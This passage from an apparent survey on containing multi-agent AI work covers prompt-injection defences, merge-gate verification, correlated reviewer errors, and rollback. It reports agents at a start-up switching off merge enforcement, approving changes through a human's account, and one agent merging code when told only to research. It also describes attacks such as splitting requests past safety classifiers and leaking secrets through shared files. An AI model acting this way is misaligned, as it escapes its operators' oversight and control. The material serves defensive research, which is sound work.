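Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench is an existing set of 24 tasks involving poisoned memory, hijacked agents and stolen data. Bench-Corp is their own set of 20 longer office jobs. In half the runs, the instructions encouraged the model to take shortcuts and obey text it found while working.

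| | Tasks completed | Runs with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench, undefended agent | 648 of 720 | 235 of 720 |
| AgentThreatBench, APPA | 510 of 720 | 0 of 720 |
| Bench-Corp, APPA without enforcement | 546 of 600 | 197 of 600 |
| Bench-Corp, APPA | 535 of 600 | 0 of 600 |

No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs with APPA's defence on. Agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, depending on the model, the benchmark and the instructions. The defence had almost no effect on task completion on Bench-Corp but reduced it considerably on AgentThreatBench, where most of the failures came from tasks about memory. More than half of those memory failures came from three tasks in which the scorer required an exact phrase that a correct fixed-form answer didn't contain.

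Removing child branches cut GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate on Bench-Corp from 88% to 56.5%, but still no attacks succeeded. The checks on tool calls were enough to stop the attacks, so the branches made the system more useful rather than more secure, by letting agents keep working after reading something risky. Removing APPA's suggestions for how to get past a refused call had a larger effect, cutting completion to 35%. The full system ran earlier than these two reduced versions, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

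Zero successful attacks in 1,320 runs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the runs repeat 44 task designs. The team also wrote Bench-Corp to exercise the mechanisms that APPA provides. They had a good reason not to use AgentDojo, though, because GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of its planted instructions in 160 undefended office runs. Any defence would therefore get a perfect score with that model. The AgentDojo results for FIDES come from models that are much more susceptible to planted instructions.

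The comparison with FIDES is the weakest part of the evaluation. On Bench-Corp, agents using FIDES completed 36% to 46% of tasks, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs. But the APPA team wrote both versions of the FIDES policies, and neither included Bench-Corp's rules about exact recipients, the order of steps, outside approval or sending something only once, so the agents couldn't enforce those rules. In a separate test, both versions blocked all 30 forbidden deliveries and all 30 permitted ones, because the policies didn't link each record to the people entitled to it. APPA also blocked all 30 forbidden deliveries, but completed 24 of the 30 permitted ones.

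FIDES did better than APPA in one case, with DeepSeek and ordinary instructions on AgentThreatBench, where one version of FIDES completed 87 of 120 tasks to APPA's 77, and one attack succeeded. That version didn't check what passed from memory to the user, which helped with harmless tasks but let many attacks through when the instructions encouraged obedience. The comparison is stronger evidence for the danger of incomplete policies than for the superiority of APPA's mechanism.

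### A reader with no authority

The quarantined reader in Amazon's L3M does a similar job without labels. It can answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Eisenach and colleagues compare it to CaMeL, but they create the separation with permissions and a small program instead of tags on data.

L3M's reader starts with none of the first agent's files or permissions. APPA's child starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation and depends on its label to keep that conversation private, so L3M's reader would leak less if the surrounding software had a flaw. But APPA's child has more context about the task, which should help with questions that need it.

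But L3M doesn't force an agent to use the reader. An agent that fetches the page itself takes in the planted instruction and keeps all its permissions. APPA would lower that agent's label and refuse its next sensitive call. An operator could combine the two approaches by giving the reader an empty start and labelling any agent that bypasses it.

The bit count can also limit how much secret information leaks out. Suppose one agent can read a company's source code but has no network access, and it sends questions to a second agent that can search the web but can't see the code. If the first agent's messages always total exactly *k* bytes, at most 8*k* bits about the code can escape, however much the second agent sends. With 100 bytes of questions, the limit is 800 bits. This holds only if the agents have no other channel between them, such as the timing of messages. L3M doesn't yet enforce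 such a budget, and its labels for kinds of information, such as payroll data, are designed but not implemented.

Limiting an agent's authority also lowers its success rate. On 37 command-line tasks with Claude Opus 5, L3M's success rate within three attempts was 41.7% when the agent could run shell commands and 27.0% when it had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. Claude Code, with no permission checks, reached 59.5%, though L3M had not yet been tuned for performance.

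### Labels on shared files

A label that exists only in an agent's context is lost when the agent saves a file and another agent opens it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a ledger that records a label for every file coding agents share. Each label combines a trust level (trusted, sanitised, derived or untrusted) with a sensitivity (public or sensitive). When an agent writes to a file, the agent's label is compared with the file's, and the file takes the lower trust level and the higher sensitivity of the two. When another agent reads the file, that agent's label changes in the same way.

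The ledger can reveal an attack that no single action gives away. In one test case, agent A reads a secret and writes an encoded version of it to a notes file. Agent B reads the notes and posts a routine report to a website it is allowed to use. The task's rules allow each step. But the ledger marks the notes as sensitive when A writes them, and marks B as sensitive when B reads them, so the software blocks B's post.

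The team compared three policies on 12 attacks and 12 legitimate jobs, each with five steps.

| Policy | Attacks blocked, of 12 | Legitimate jobs blocked, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Check each action separately | 8 | 0 |
| Mark each agent and file as tainted or clean | 12 | 10 |
| Two-part labels with the ledger | 12 | 0 |

All ten jobs that the second policy blocked began with outside input, such as a bug report or a contributor's comment. After reading it, the agent could no longer edit code or run tests. The same loss of useful work appeared in the FIDES experiments with a simple labelled agent.

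The two-part labels avoid this loss partly by raising an agent's trust level after it summarises untrusted text, which is questionable. For example, an agent that has read an untrusted bug report may only inspect local files. Once it has produced a structured summary of the report, its trust level rises to "derived", and it may edit shared files and run tests without a network connection. MemLineage instead carries the low trust level into every summary, because a summary of a false page is usually false too. Under the ledger's rules, the researcher could summarise the Alder page and then write the false figure into the shared notes.

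The scheme still helps against stolen secrets and planted commands, because a "derived" label continues to block network access and arbitrary programs. It would do little to contain a falsehood. The evidence for it is also preliminary, since Hegelich and colleagues wrote both the scheme and the test cases, which were prepared lists of tool calls with no live model. They tested only 12 attacks, so the 95% confidence interval for the share blocked extends down to 74%. In a larger test of 132 single steps, the software blocked 124 before the team added rules for what it had missed.

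### Who writes the labels

All of these systems enforce the labels and policies people give them, including bad ones. AgentDojo's data had no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Operators can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. FIDES's perfect score therefore shows what the system can achieve with correct labels, but it doesn't measure how often operators will label data correctly.

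Formal methods don't remove this difficulty. Eisenach and colleagues note that if a person gives one agent both the project's source code and access to any website, L3M will enforce those permissions even though they allow the code to leak. In Nikolaou and colleagues' approach, a language model can turn a user's written requirements into logical formulas, but the model checker can prove only that the plan satisfies the formulas, not that they capture what the user meant. CaMeL's policies have a further weakness because developers write them in ordinary Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that features of the language, such as its loose handling of data types, make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

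Cautious defaults make missing labels less dangerous. If a tool in APPA has no contract, the software labels its results as unknown and lets the agent continue until a sensitive action depends on them. An approved program must then assign a label no higher than a preset ceiling, or the action fails. A forgotten label therefore wastes some work but doesn't let poisoned content through, though such content can still get through if the program rates a hostile page too highly.

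A merge gate also needs far fewer labels than a system that tracks every value an agent handles. It can assign trust by source, with 0 for anything from the open web and 2 for the certifier's register, so nobody has to judge whether each page is trustworthy. It then needs one rule for each destination, such as the draft, the team's memory and the list of approved suppliers. A small team can write and review these by hand.

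Simple labels block a lot of legitimate work, so operators will want exceptions. They may decide to trust a certain form, treat a summary as cleaner than its source, or let a manager approve a transfer. Each exception raises a label or overrides a check, so a mistake in one lets poison in. Human approval is a weak safeguard because people get used to granting it. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

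The difficulty of writing policies is therefore a stronger objection to the exceptions than to the labels. An operator can keep web material out of the team's memory with one rule and no exceptions. The filter report needs an exception, because the researcher's notes start at trust level 0 and the company wants a report it can rely on. Somebody has to raise the notes' label, and the only good reason to do so is that a check has found the figures correct.

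## Checking a branch before it is merged

The only good reason to raise the trust label on the researcher's notes is that a verifier has found them correct, but verifiers make mistakes. Those mistakes affect whether two premises of the containment argument hold: premise 3, that the merge gate catches harmful contributions, and premise 4, that branches that pass separately are safe together.

### Evidence that is cheap to check

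Checking work can be much easier than doing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number may take a long search, but anyone can multiply them together to confirm the answer. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to programs from untrusted sources and called it *proof-carrying code*:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that a program must never write outside its own memory.
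2. The producer sends a program together with a formal proof that the program obeys the policy.
3. The receiver runs a small checker, which confirms that every step of the proof is valid and that the proof is about this program.
4. If the check succeeds, the receiver runs the program. Otherwise the receiver rejects it.

The producer does the hard part, finding the proof. The receiver doesn't need to trust the producer, because a bogus proof fails the check. But a valid proof guarantees only that the program follows the policy. For example, a program that never writes outside its memory can still calculate the wrong average.

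Tagliabue and Greco built a looser version in October 2025 for agents that repair data pipelines on the Bauplan platform. They deliberately broke a pipeline by introducing a mismatch between two software packages, then gave an agent tools to read the logs, query tables, open branches and start runs. When the agent proposes a repair, an ordinary program outside its control runs the yes-or-no verifier on the agent's branch, and the repair merges only if the verifier returns yes.

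The data engineer decides which properties of the output tables matter to the business and writes a function that checks them, so the agent doesn't have to prove anything. For the filter ranking, the function might check that every filter in the lab results appears exactly once. If the check passes, today's tables have that property, whereas a proof would cover every run of the program.

Tagliabue and Greco present the prototype as a demonstration that the design is feasible, not as a benchmark. Success rates varied greatly between models, and those that failed, such as GPT-5-mini, did not damage the lakehouse. This is better evidence for the branches than for the verifier, since a failed repair on a branch can't damage production. The demonstration doesn't show how many bad repairs a verifier would let through.

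### What each kind of verifier can miss

| Verifier | What a pass means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The work satisfies a stated formula in every case | Anything the formula leaves out, such as whether a lead figure is true |
| Test | The work gives the expected result in the chosen cases | Other cases, and mistakes in the expected result |
| Data-quality rule | The values have the right form and range | A false value of the right form, such as 99% |
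| Reviewing agent | A model found no fault that it considered serious | Faults it overlooks and falsehoods it believes |
| Person | Somebody with authority accepted the work | Whatever that person didn't read or couldn't judge |

If a program compares a number with the certifier's register, a planted page can't make it accept a number that doesn't match. The first three kinds of verifier share this strength, but they check only what somebody thought to specify. If a check is itself wrong, they can also enforce the mistake consistently, as the faulty test did in Vaid's experiments.

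Human and agent reviewers can notice a problem that nobody anticipated, such as a paragraph that flatters one filter. Most measurements of how well they do this come from code review.

### How often reviewing agents catch errors

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 past code changes that each introduced a bug. In the 1,000 open-source cases, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people had found the other half after it. Each reviewing agent received the change, its description and the repository as it stood at the time, with no hint that there was a bug. A bug counted as caught if it was among the agent's five most serious findings.

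The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the open-source bugs. Its reviews cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes on average. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, caught 47.7%. The original human reviewers had caught 50%, but that figure results from how the researchers chose the cases, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent is a better reviewer than a person. Opus 5 found 80% of the bugs the human reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had missed, so together they would have caught 82%.

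Performance fell by up to 25.5% on code from two large private repositories, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) used a different set of known defects, and the strongest agent tested caught only about a third of them. Detection rates therefore depend on the bugs as much as on the reviewer, so operators need to measure them on their own work.

The simple model of spread with six readers allows the gate to miss at most one bad contribution in three. A reviewer that misses 28% is just within that limit, but a modest drop in its detection rate on private code would put it over. These bugs were also accidental, whereas an attacker can keep rewriting a contribution until a copy of the reviewer approves it.

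A review is also hard to turn into a yes-or-no decision. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, so a gate that blocked every branch with a finding would block nearly everything. The agent's top finding was the known bug in only 42% of cases. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the other findings were false alarms, but *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend to criticise correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

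*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) compared outcomes for 3,109 pull requests written by agents. Projects merged 45% of those that only agents had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The difference may partly reflect which pull requests people chose to review. But among 98 pull requests that only agents had reviewed and that were closed without merging, 60% had reviews in which at most 30% of the comments were useful.

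### When the reviewer fails with the author

A reviewer that reads the researcher's branch also reads anything that came from the Alder page. If the notes contain a copied instruction to approve them and the reviewer obeys it, the gate now relies on a second poisoned sub-agent. A false statement may be enough to get the notes approved, even without an instruction. Yang and colleagues found cases in which reviewing agents trusted a misleading description or code comment, so a line stating that "the lead figure matches the register" could lead a reviewer to skip that check.

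The operator can reduce this risk by showing the reviewer less. To check the lead figure, the reviewer needs only the claim and access to the register. MechMath's verifiers work this way. But a reviewer can't judge whether a summary is slanted without reading it.

Even a reviewer that never sees the poison may share the author's blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If the checkers accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then both accept a share

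*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. If the weaker checker also accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, both accept 5%, ten times as many, and the weaker checker adds nothing.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 open models, using one method of reading judgements from a model's internal activity. It averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the share of false claims that both checkers accept from 2.9% to 2.2%. Keeping the same family but halving the weaker checker's error rate would cut it to 2.0%. In their data, using different families barely helped. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims,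 compared with 8.9% for two from different families. With another method of reading the models' judgements, the figures were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families.

Adding more reviewers has similar limits. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, even though at least one model was right on 98% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared mistakes were more common among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. As models improve, the errors that reviewers still make may therefore become more alike.

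Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The operator asks both checkers about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both checkers accept both statements, they must have made an error together. But a checker misled by the Alder page would accept the false figure and reject the true one. Those answers are consistent, so the test wouldn't expose the error.

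Experiments on code also suggest that a reviewer's ability matters at least as much as its independence. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and review each other's drafts. The reviewer couldn't run the code and returned either the original program or a corrected one.

| Writer | Solved without review | Solved after review by Claude | Solved after review by Codex |
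|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own drafts considerably when it reviewed them, so review can help even when the author and reviewer are the same model. But when Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 failing programs and broke 13 working ones. A reviewer at a merge gate should therefore report faults without editing the branch, or the gate should check each edit as new work.

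In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models, because the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A lightweight model from another company did no better than Opus 4.6. Song couldn't verify some of the records of the same-model reviews, so the result is tentative.

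### Who approved the merge?

A gate can also require a person's approval, which assumes that any approval from the person's account came from that person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) tests that assumption at Bashi AI, a start-up with three engineers that builds credit-analysis software. Manji, the technical lead, directed many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through one GitHub account. The study covers 786 changes merged over twelve weeks, and Manji linked 657 of them to agents.

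The company's rule required approval from an account other than the author's and a passing automatic check. Manji wrote a test that works out from GitHub's records whether each merge met the rule, without relying on GitHub to have enforced it. If *h* is the final version of the branch and *t* is the time of the merge, both of these conditions must hold:

- **Approval.** Before *t*, somebody other than the author approved *h*. This was that reviewer's latest verdict, and nobody had dismissed it.
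- **Check.** Of the runs of the required check on *h* that started before *t*, the latest also finished before *t* and succeeded.

Both conditions specify the exact version because a branch can change after its approval. After the team began working under the rule on 28 September, GitHub dismissed at least one approval on a quarter of the changes because a later commit had changed the branch.

| Period in 2026, excluding routine dependency updates | Merges | Merges that passed the test |
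|---|---|---|
| To 27 September, when administrators could usually bypass the rule | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| 3 to 16 October, all branches | 273 | 267 |
| 3 to 16 October, main branch only | 263 | 263 |

From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch passed the check. In 71 of them, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the lead's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also showed signs that an agent had worked on it. GitHub recorded one person proposing each change and another accepting it. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to agents, but kept no record of which.

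An engineer approved each of the other 192 merges, but not necessarily after a person had read all the code. One engineer said that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided whether to approve the merge. Both engineers said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. Reading the change alone added little. This supports comparing the lead figure with the register instead of asking somebody to reread the notes.

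Some merges failed the test because agents switched off enforcement before individual merges during an emergency and restored it afterwards. Others failed because a script read a general status instead of the required check and recorded failed checks as passes. Agents had also built a stack of eight changes, each based on the one below, and one agent merged the upper seven through working branches that the rule didn't cover. It merged all seven in 58 seconds, before the checks on six of them had started. These merges didn't break the company's rule, because the combined change went through the full gate before it reached the main branch.

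Most of these gaps existed because agents held credentials that could change the gate. Written instructions weren't enough to restrain them. In August, an agent told only to research and report merged two changes. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people, and letting only people change the protection settings. The company hadn't made these changes when Manji finished the study. The case is small, with two weeks of full enforcement, and Manji ran the agents and managed the engineers, but an approval made through a borrowed account would look the same at a company of any size.

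Even with a real approval, a branch can merge before the reviewer's conditions are met. Just after the study period, an engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody fix a misleading figure first. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. A reviewer who sets a condition should therefore reject the branch until the author meets it.

### Two good branches that fail together

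All these checks cover one branch at a time, but premise 4 concerns what happens when several merge. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) illustrates the problem with an online price list. Agent A speeds up the list by caching each price, and changes the existing update function to delete the cached copy whenever a price changes. Meanwhile, agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database.

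Suppose B's test reads a price of 100, changes it to 80 and reads it again.

| Version | Second reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, using the existing update function | 80 | Pass |
| B alone, with no cache | 80 | Pass |
| A and B merged | 100 | Fail |

In the merged version, B's function changes the database but leaves A's copy in place. Neither agent made a mistake given the code it could see, and Git finds no conflict. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) calls this a semantic conflict and distinguishes it from a textual conflict, which Git detects, and a build conflict, which stops the merged program from compiling.

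It isn't clear how common such failures are. Xia and colleagues took 417 pairs of changes that Django, a popular web framework, had already accepted, and had agents redo each pair separately. The combination caused 1 of 834 runs to fail. When the researchers instead altered a function that the agent's code relied on, without telling the agent, 105 of 108 runs failed. The accepted changes may have rarely caused failures because developers had already made them compatible, while the altered functions were designed to cause failures. The rate for agents' unreviewed work could be anywhere between these two rates.

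*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) gives an example from a less contrived setting. One sub-agent called another's module with an argument the module didn't accept, and 34 tests failed until a third sub-agent fixed the error.

In Xia and colleagues' constructed tasks, giving an agent a short, accurate message about another agent's change prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs. But if sub-agents write these messages, a poisoned one could use them to influence its neighbours, so the software should generate each message from the change itself.

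### Testing the combination in a merge queue

A *merge queue* tests each branch together with everything due to merge before it. If *M* is the current shared state, the price list would go through these steps:

1. A joins the queue, followed by B.
2. The queue builds *M* + A in a temporary branch and runs the tests, which pass.
3. It builds *M* + A + B and runs the tests again. B's test fails.
4. *M* + A becomes the new shared state, and B goes back to its author with the failed test.

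To save time, a queue can start step 3 before step 2 finishes, assuming that A will pass. If A fails, the queue has to rebuild and retest everything behind A.

Thirty branches form 435 pairs, and some failures appear only when three or more branches are combined. A merge queue avoids testing every combination by testing only the states that would become the shared state. If no branch fails, that takes 30 rounds of tests. Manji lists merge queues among the remedies for the gaps at Bashi AI, but the company had only prepared for one.

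A queue catches only the problems its tests expose. If B's test didn't read the price before changing it, the cache would hold no old copy and the merged version would pass. The queue would catch the contradiction between the town's population and its library budget only if somebody had written a check that the budget per resident matches the total.

Repairing a failed combination of branches can do further damage. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents writing parts of the same program stored their data in incompatible forms. A merging agent that had the full specification produced a program that passed 30 of 31 tests, while one that had only a list of the conflicts produced a program that passed 2. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* reports 12 cases, in 7 of 70 runs, in which at least five working tests began to fail after the main agent edited a sub-agent's module.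 Of the 197 tests lost, 108 never passed again. The gate should therefore test a repaired merge from the beginning, even if every branch in it had already passed.

### Harmless parts that break a policy together

Pieces of work can also combine into something that functions correctly but breaks a rule. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (2026), a study from an AAAI symposium, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues tested 14 requests that a company employee might make in finance, security or human resources. None contained planted text. An orchestrator running a small open model split each request into three sub-tasks, and two safety classifiers passed all 42. In 10 of the 14 scenarios, the researchers judged that the whole plan broke the company's policy.

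In one scenario, an employee asked for live customer account data to be sent to board members' personal devices. One sub-task extracted the records, another reformatted them and a third set up the external feed. Each step is routine, but together they send personal data outside the company without the required agreement. Other scenarios combined personnel fields that were harmless separately but could identify individuals together. Branches could create the same problem if each added one field to a shared table.

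The researchers also report that a check of the whole plan caught all ten violations and flagged none of the eight harmless plans. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a plan counted as a violation only if the main part of that check, a language-model judge, flagged it. A separate set of rules about where data may flow is a fairer test, because its results didn't affect which plans counted as violations. These rules flagged nine of the ten violations and none of the harmless plans.

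A different language model, prompted to reason through each plan, found a suspicious step in all 14, so the problem may have been detectable from a single step and the classifiers may have been too crude. The models were small and the agents simulated, so 71% is not an estimate of how often this happens in companies. But the scenarios do show that a plan whose parts each pass a check may not pass as a whole.

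A merge gate can apply a data-flow rule to the combined result, for example by rejecting any shared table that contains both a birth date and a salary. This check comes too late if a sub-agent sends data to an external feed, because the data leaves the company when the sub-agent runs. Rules about outside actions therefore have to apply before the orchestrator starts the sub-agents.

### Merge rules in BONSAI

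Spinner, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, describe a workspace for building data-visualisation software that checks both the parts and the whole. A lead agent divides a task among coding agents, each with its own branch, and software stops two of them from writing to the same files. The work then moves towards the main branch in stages:

1. The lead agent checks each result against criteria fixed in advance. It returns failed work with comments, and passes it to a person after a set number of attempts.
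2. Successful branches merge into an *integration branch* for the whole task. All the parts have to pass before this branch can merge into main.
3. If branches conflict, a specialised agent tries to resolve the conflict. If it can't, agents redo the work or a person takes over.
4. The lead agent reviews the combined result.
5. By default, only a person can approve work for merging, although the operator can set rules that let the top-level agent review some of it instead.

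The integration branch works much like a merge queue, but for one task at a time, so two tasks that each pass could still clash on main. The lead agent is also a weak point, because it writes the criteria, assigns the work and judges the result. If it has read the planted page, its criteria may already favour the Alder.

Spinner and colleagues tested the system by rebuilding two published visualisation tools. They did not simulate attacks or count the errors that reached main. A person had to approve each new software service before other parts of the system could use it, which delayed the second project. The team suggests using temporary stand-ins for services awaiting approval, and describes manual review as a practical bottleneck as the number of services grows.

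### When review becomes the bottleneck

Sheng and colleagues predict that "verification will soon be the bottleneck", and a simple calculation supports this. If 30 sub-agents each finish four branches a day and a person needs 20 minutes to review one, the 120 branches take 40 hours to review, which is full-time work for five people. Agents like the one Yang and colleagues tested could review them all for about $356, at $2.97 per branch.

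At Bashi AI, the number of merges rose from 45 to 129 a week after the review rule took effect, and the median time from opening a change to merging it rose from 1 hour to nearly 22. Manji warns against attributing either increase to the rule, because the automatic checks and the mix of work changed in the same weeks. The engineers' answers suggest that people cope with that volume partly by not reading every change in full. One said they usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line", and that approving a change again after a routine update took almost no effort.

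The benefit of more computing power depends on how the operator uses it. Yang and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging the reviewer to explore the code raised detection by 5.8% for 10% more money. Using several agents raised it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

People's time is best spent where no program can do the check and a mistake would spread widely. For the filter report, a program can compare the lead figure with the register, and an agent can review the draft's wording. A person should decide whether to add Alder to the list of approved suppliers, because many later agents will rely on that entry.

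Yang and colleagues found that agents were much less likely to catch a bug in a larger change, and they cite earlier research showing the same for people. If reviewers can't keep up with small branches, running fewer sub-agents is therefore safer than reviewing branches in large batches to save time.

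## Undoing a bad merge

No merge gate catches everything, so premise 5 of the containment argument requires that the operator can remove any bad content that gets merged. Suppose the false lead figure merges and somebody notices two weeks later. The operator has to stop the researcher so that it can't write the figure again. The operator also has to remove the figure from the shared workspace and find everything other agents have built on it.

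There is little evidence on how well rollback works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found only 27 that offer any way to roll back. None of the 27 reports how often recovery from corruption succeeds or what resources it takes.

### Stopping the sub-agent

Discarding a branch doesn't stop the agent that wrote it. The orchestrator should shut down the agent's whole container, because some products' stop commands leave processes running. It should also revoke the agent's credentials, since a copy may be in use elsewhere.

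Cancelling an agent's credentials can fail without anyone noticing. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), researchers logged an agent out and waited until two receivers had confirmed the change. The gateway normally refused the agent's later calls, but they still reached the tool server when the researchers cut off updates to one service after the confirmation. An operator can check that the cancellation worked by making a harmless call with the cancelled credentials, much as Cline now tests its old tokens.

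The orchestrator should also pause any agent working from the researcher's notes. Otherwise the list of things to clean up keeps growing while the operator works through it.

### Removing the contribution

Suppose the shared workspace has this history:

| Commit | What the merge added | Branch started from | Its agent read the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (Starting state) | | |
| 1 | Researcher's notes, with the false lead figure | Commit 0 | Wrote them |
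| 2 | Writer's draft | Commit 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Price table | Commit 1 | No |
| 4 | Warranty table | Commit 0 | No |

The operator could *revert* the notes by adding a commit that undoes that one change. Restoring commit 0 would return the whole workspace to its earlier state. The operator could also remove the notes along with either every branch that started from commit 1 or later, or only the work that the provenance record links to the notes.

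| Method | Notes | Draft | Price table | Warranty table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revert the notes | Removed | Kept, with the false figure | Kept | Kept |
| Restore commit 0 | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Remove the notes and all branches that started from commit 1 or later | Removed | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Remove the notes and whatever the record links to them | Removed | Removed | Kept | Kept |

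Reverting is quick and loses no good work, but it leaves the figure in the draft, which is the file people will read. Restoring commit 0 removes every trace from the current files, but it also removes two sound tables. After two weeks of work by thirty agents, losing the good work could do far more harm than one wrong figure.

Unmerged branches need the same treatment, because merging one that contains a copy of the figure would bring the figure back. A merge could carry a failed run's leftovers into production in the same way.

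After a revert, Git still treats the researcher's old branch as merged. If the researcher corrects one line there and merges again, Git brings in only the correction and leaves out the rest of the notes. Starting a fresh branch avoids this. A revert also leaves the false notes in the history, where an agent can read them, so the operator may want to limit who can see old commits.

### Finding what was built on it

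The last row of the table is the best result, and it depends entirely on the record showing that the writer opened the notes and that the agent compiling prices didn't.

Suppose the writer wrote a short script to copy figures from the notes into the draft, without opening the notes itself. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks files and processes from the operating system's kernel, points out that monitoring an agent doesn't automatically cover the programs and scripts it starts. A record of the writer's own tool calls would contain no link between the notes and the draft, so the operator would remove the notes and keep the draft, believing the cleanup was complete.

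If the record of what a branch's agent read is missing or known to be partial, the operator can use the commit graph instead and assume the agent read everything its branch gave it access to. The warranty branch opened before the notes merged, so its agent can't have read them in its copy of the files, but the writer's branch started from commit 1, so its agent could have. This method may discard some good work, and it doesn't cover text that reached an agent through a chat message, a cache or a shared memory outside the repository.

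*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends stating the limits of any clean-up: which descendants have been repaired and tested, which remain out of reach, and what is still uncertain. For example, an operator can support the claim that they removed the figure from every file whose record links it to the notes, but usually can't support the claim that they removed it everywhere.

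Descendants don't always have to be removed. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) proposes finding all beliefs that depend on a false premise, then either removing them or deriving them again from evidence that excludes the premise. Beliefs with independent support stay. In the draft, this would remove the paragraph on the Alder's lead removal but keep a sentence about its price if the price table supports it.

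Searching for the false fact is less reliable. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a repair system that follows provenance links to memories derived from a faulty one. The system deactivates an unsupported derived memory only if it still contains a telltale number, identifier, date or status term from the faulty one. It would deactivate "the Alder removes 99% of lead" but leave "the Alder is the safest choice" active, although both rest on the same page.

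The operator also has to repair whatever let the figure through. Otherwise, a new researcher can read the same page and the same gate can pass the figure again. Wang and colleagues recommend recording both which agent introduced a claim and which agent failed to verify it.

### Saving and restoring a whole agent

Reverting files doesn't remove the false figure from a background program that has already loaded it. Checkpoint-lite and two other systems from 2026 therefore save an agent's files and running programs together as a *checkpoint* that the operator can restore later.

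*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. For files, it freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top, and it restores them by switching back to an older stack of layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process, which shares its memory with the running one until either changes something. To restore memory, it starts a new process from that copy.

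Saving took 10.83 milliseconds on average, all while the agent waited for its language model. Restoring took 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 if the system had dropped the frozen copy to free memory and had to load a saved image. E2B, an existing sandbox that restores a whole virtual machine, took 425 milliseconds on the same work.

That speed comes partly from running many branches inside one virtual machine. The branches share a kernel and any files outside the task's repository, and DeltaBox doesn't save either. If a poisoned sub-agent changed one of those files, the change would remain after a restore.

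*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that avoids the overhead of saving too often by watching what each step does to the operating system and saving only if something lasting has changed. It skipped the save for 70% to 87% of steps, depending on the agent. On 2,063 hand-labelled steps, it never missed a change. Saving and restoring together took a median of 0.71 seconds.

The researchers also measured how much an agent loses when a system restores less than this. They crashed each task once at a random point, restored it and tested whether the result was still correct.

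| What the system restored | Correct on command-line tasks | Correct on code repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 8–13% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28–42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and running programs (Crab) | 100% | 100% |

Restoring files is therefore enough for some work but badly inadequate for other work. Crab's completion times were within 1.9% of those for the same tasks without crashes. The tests replayed recorded runs of tasks the agents had already solved, so they measure the restoring rather than the agents.

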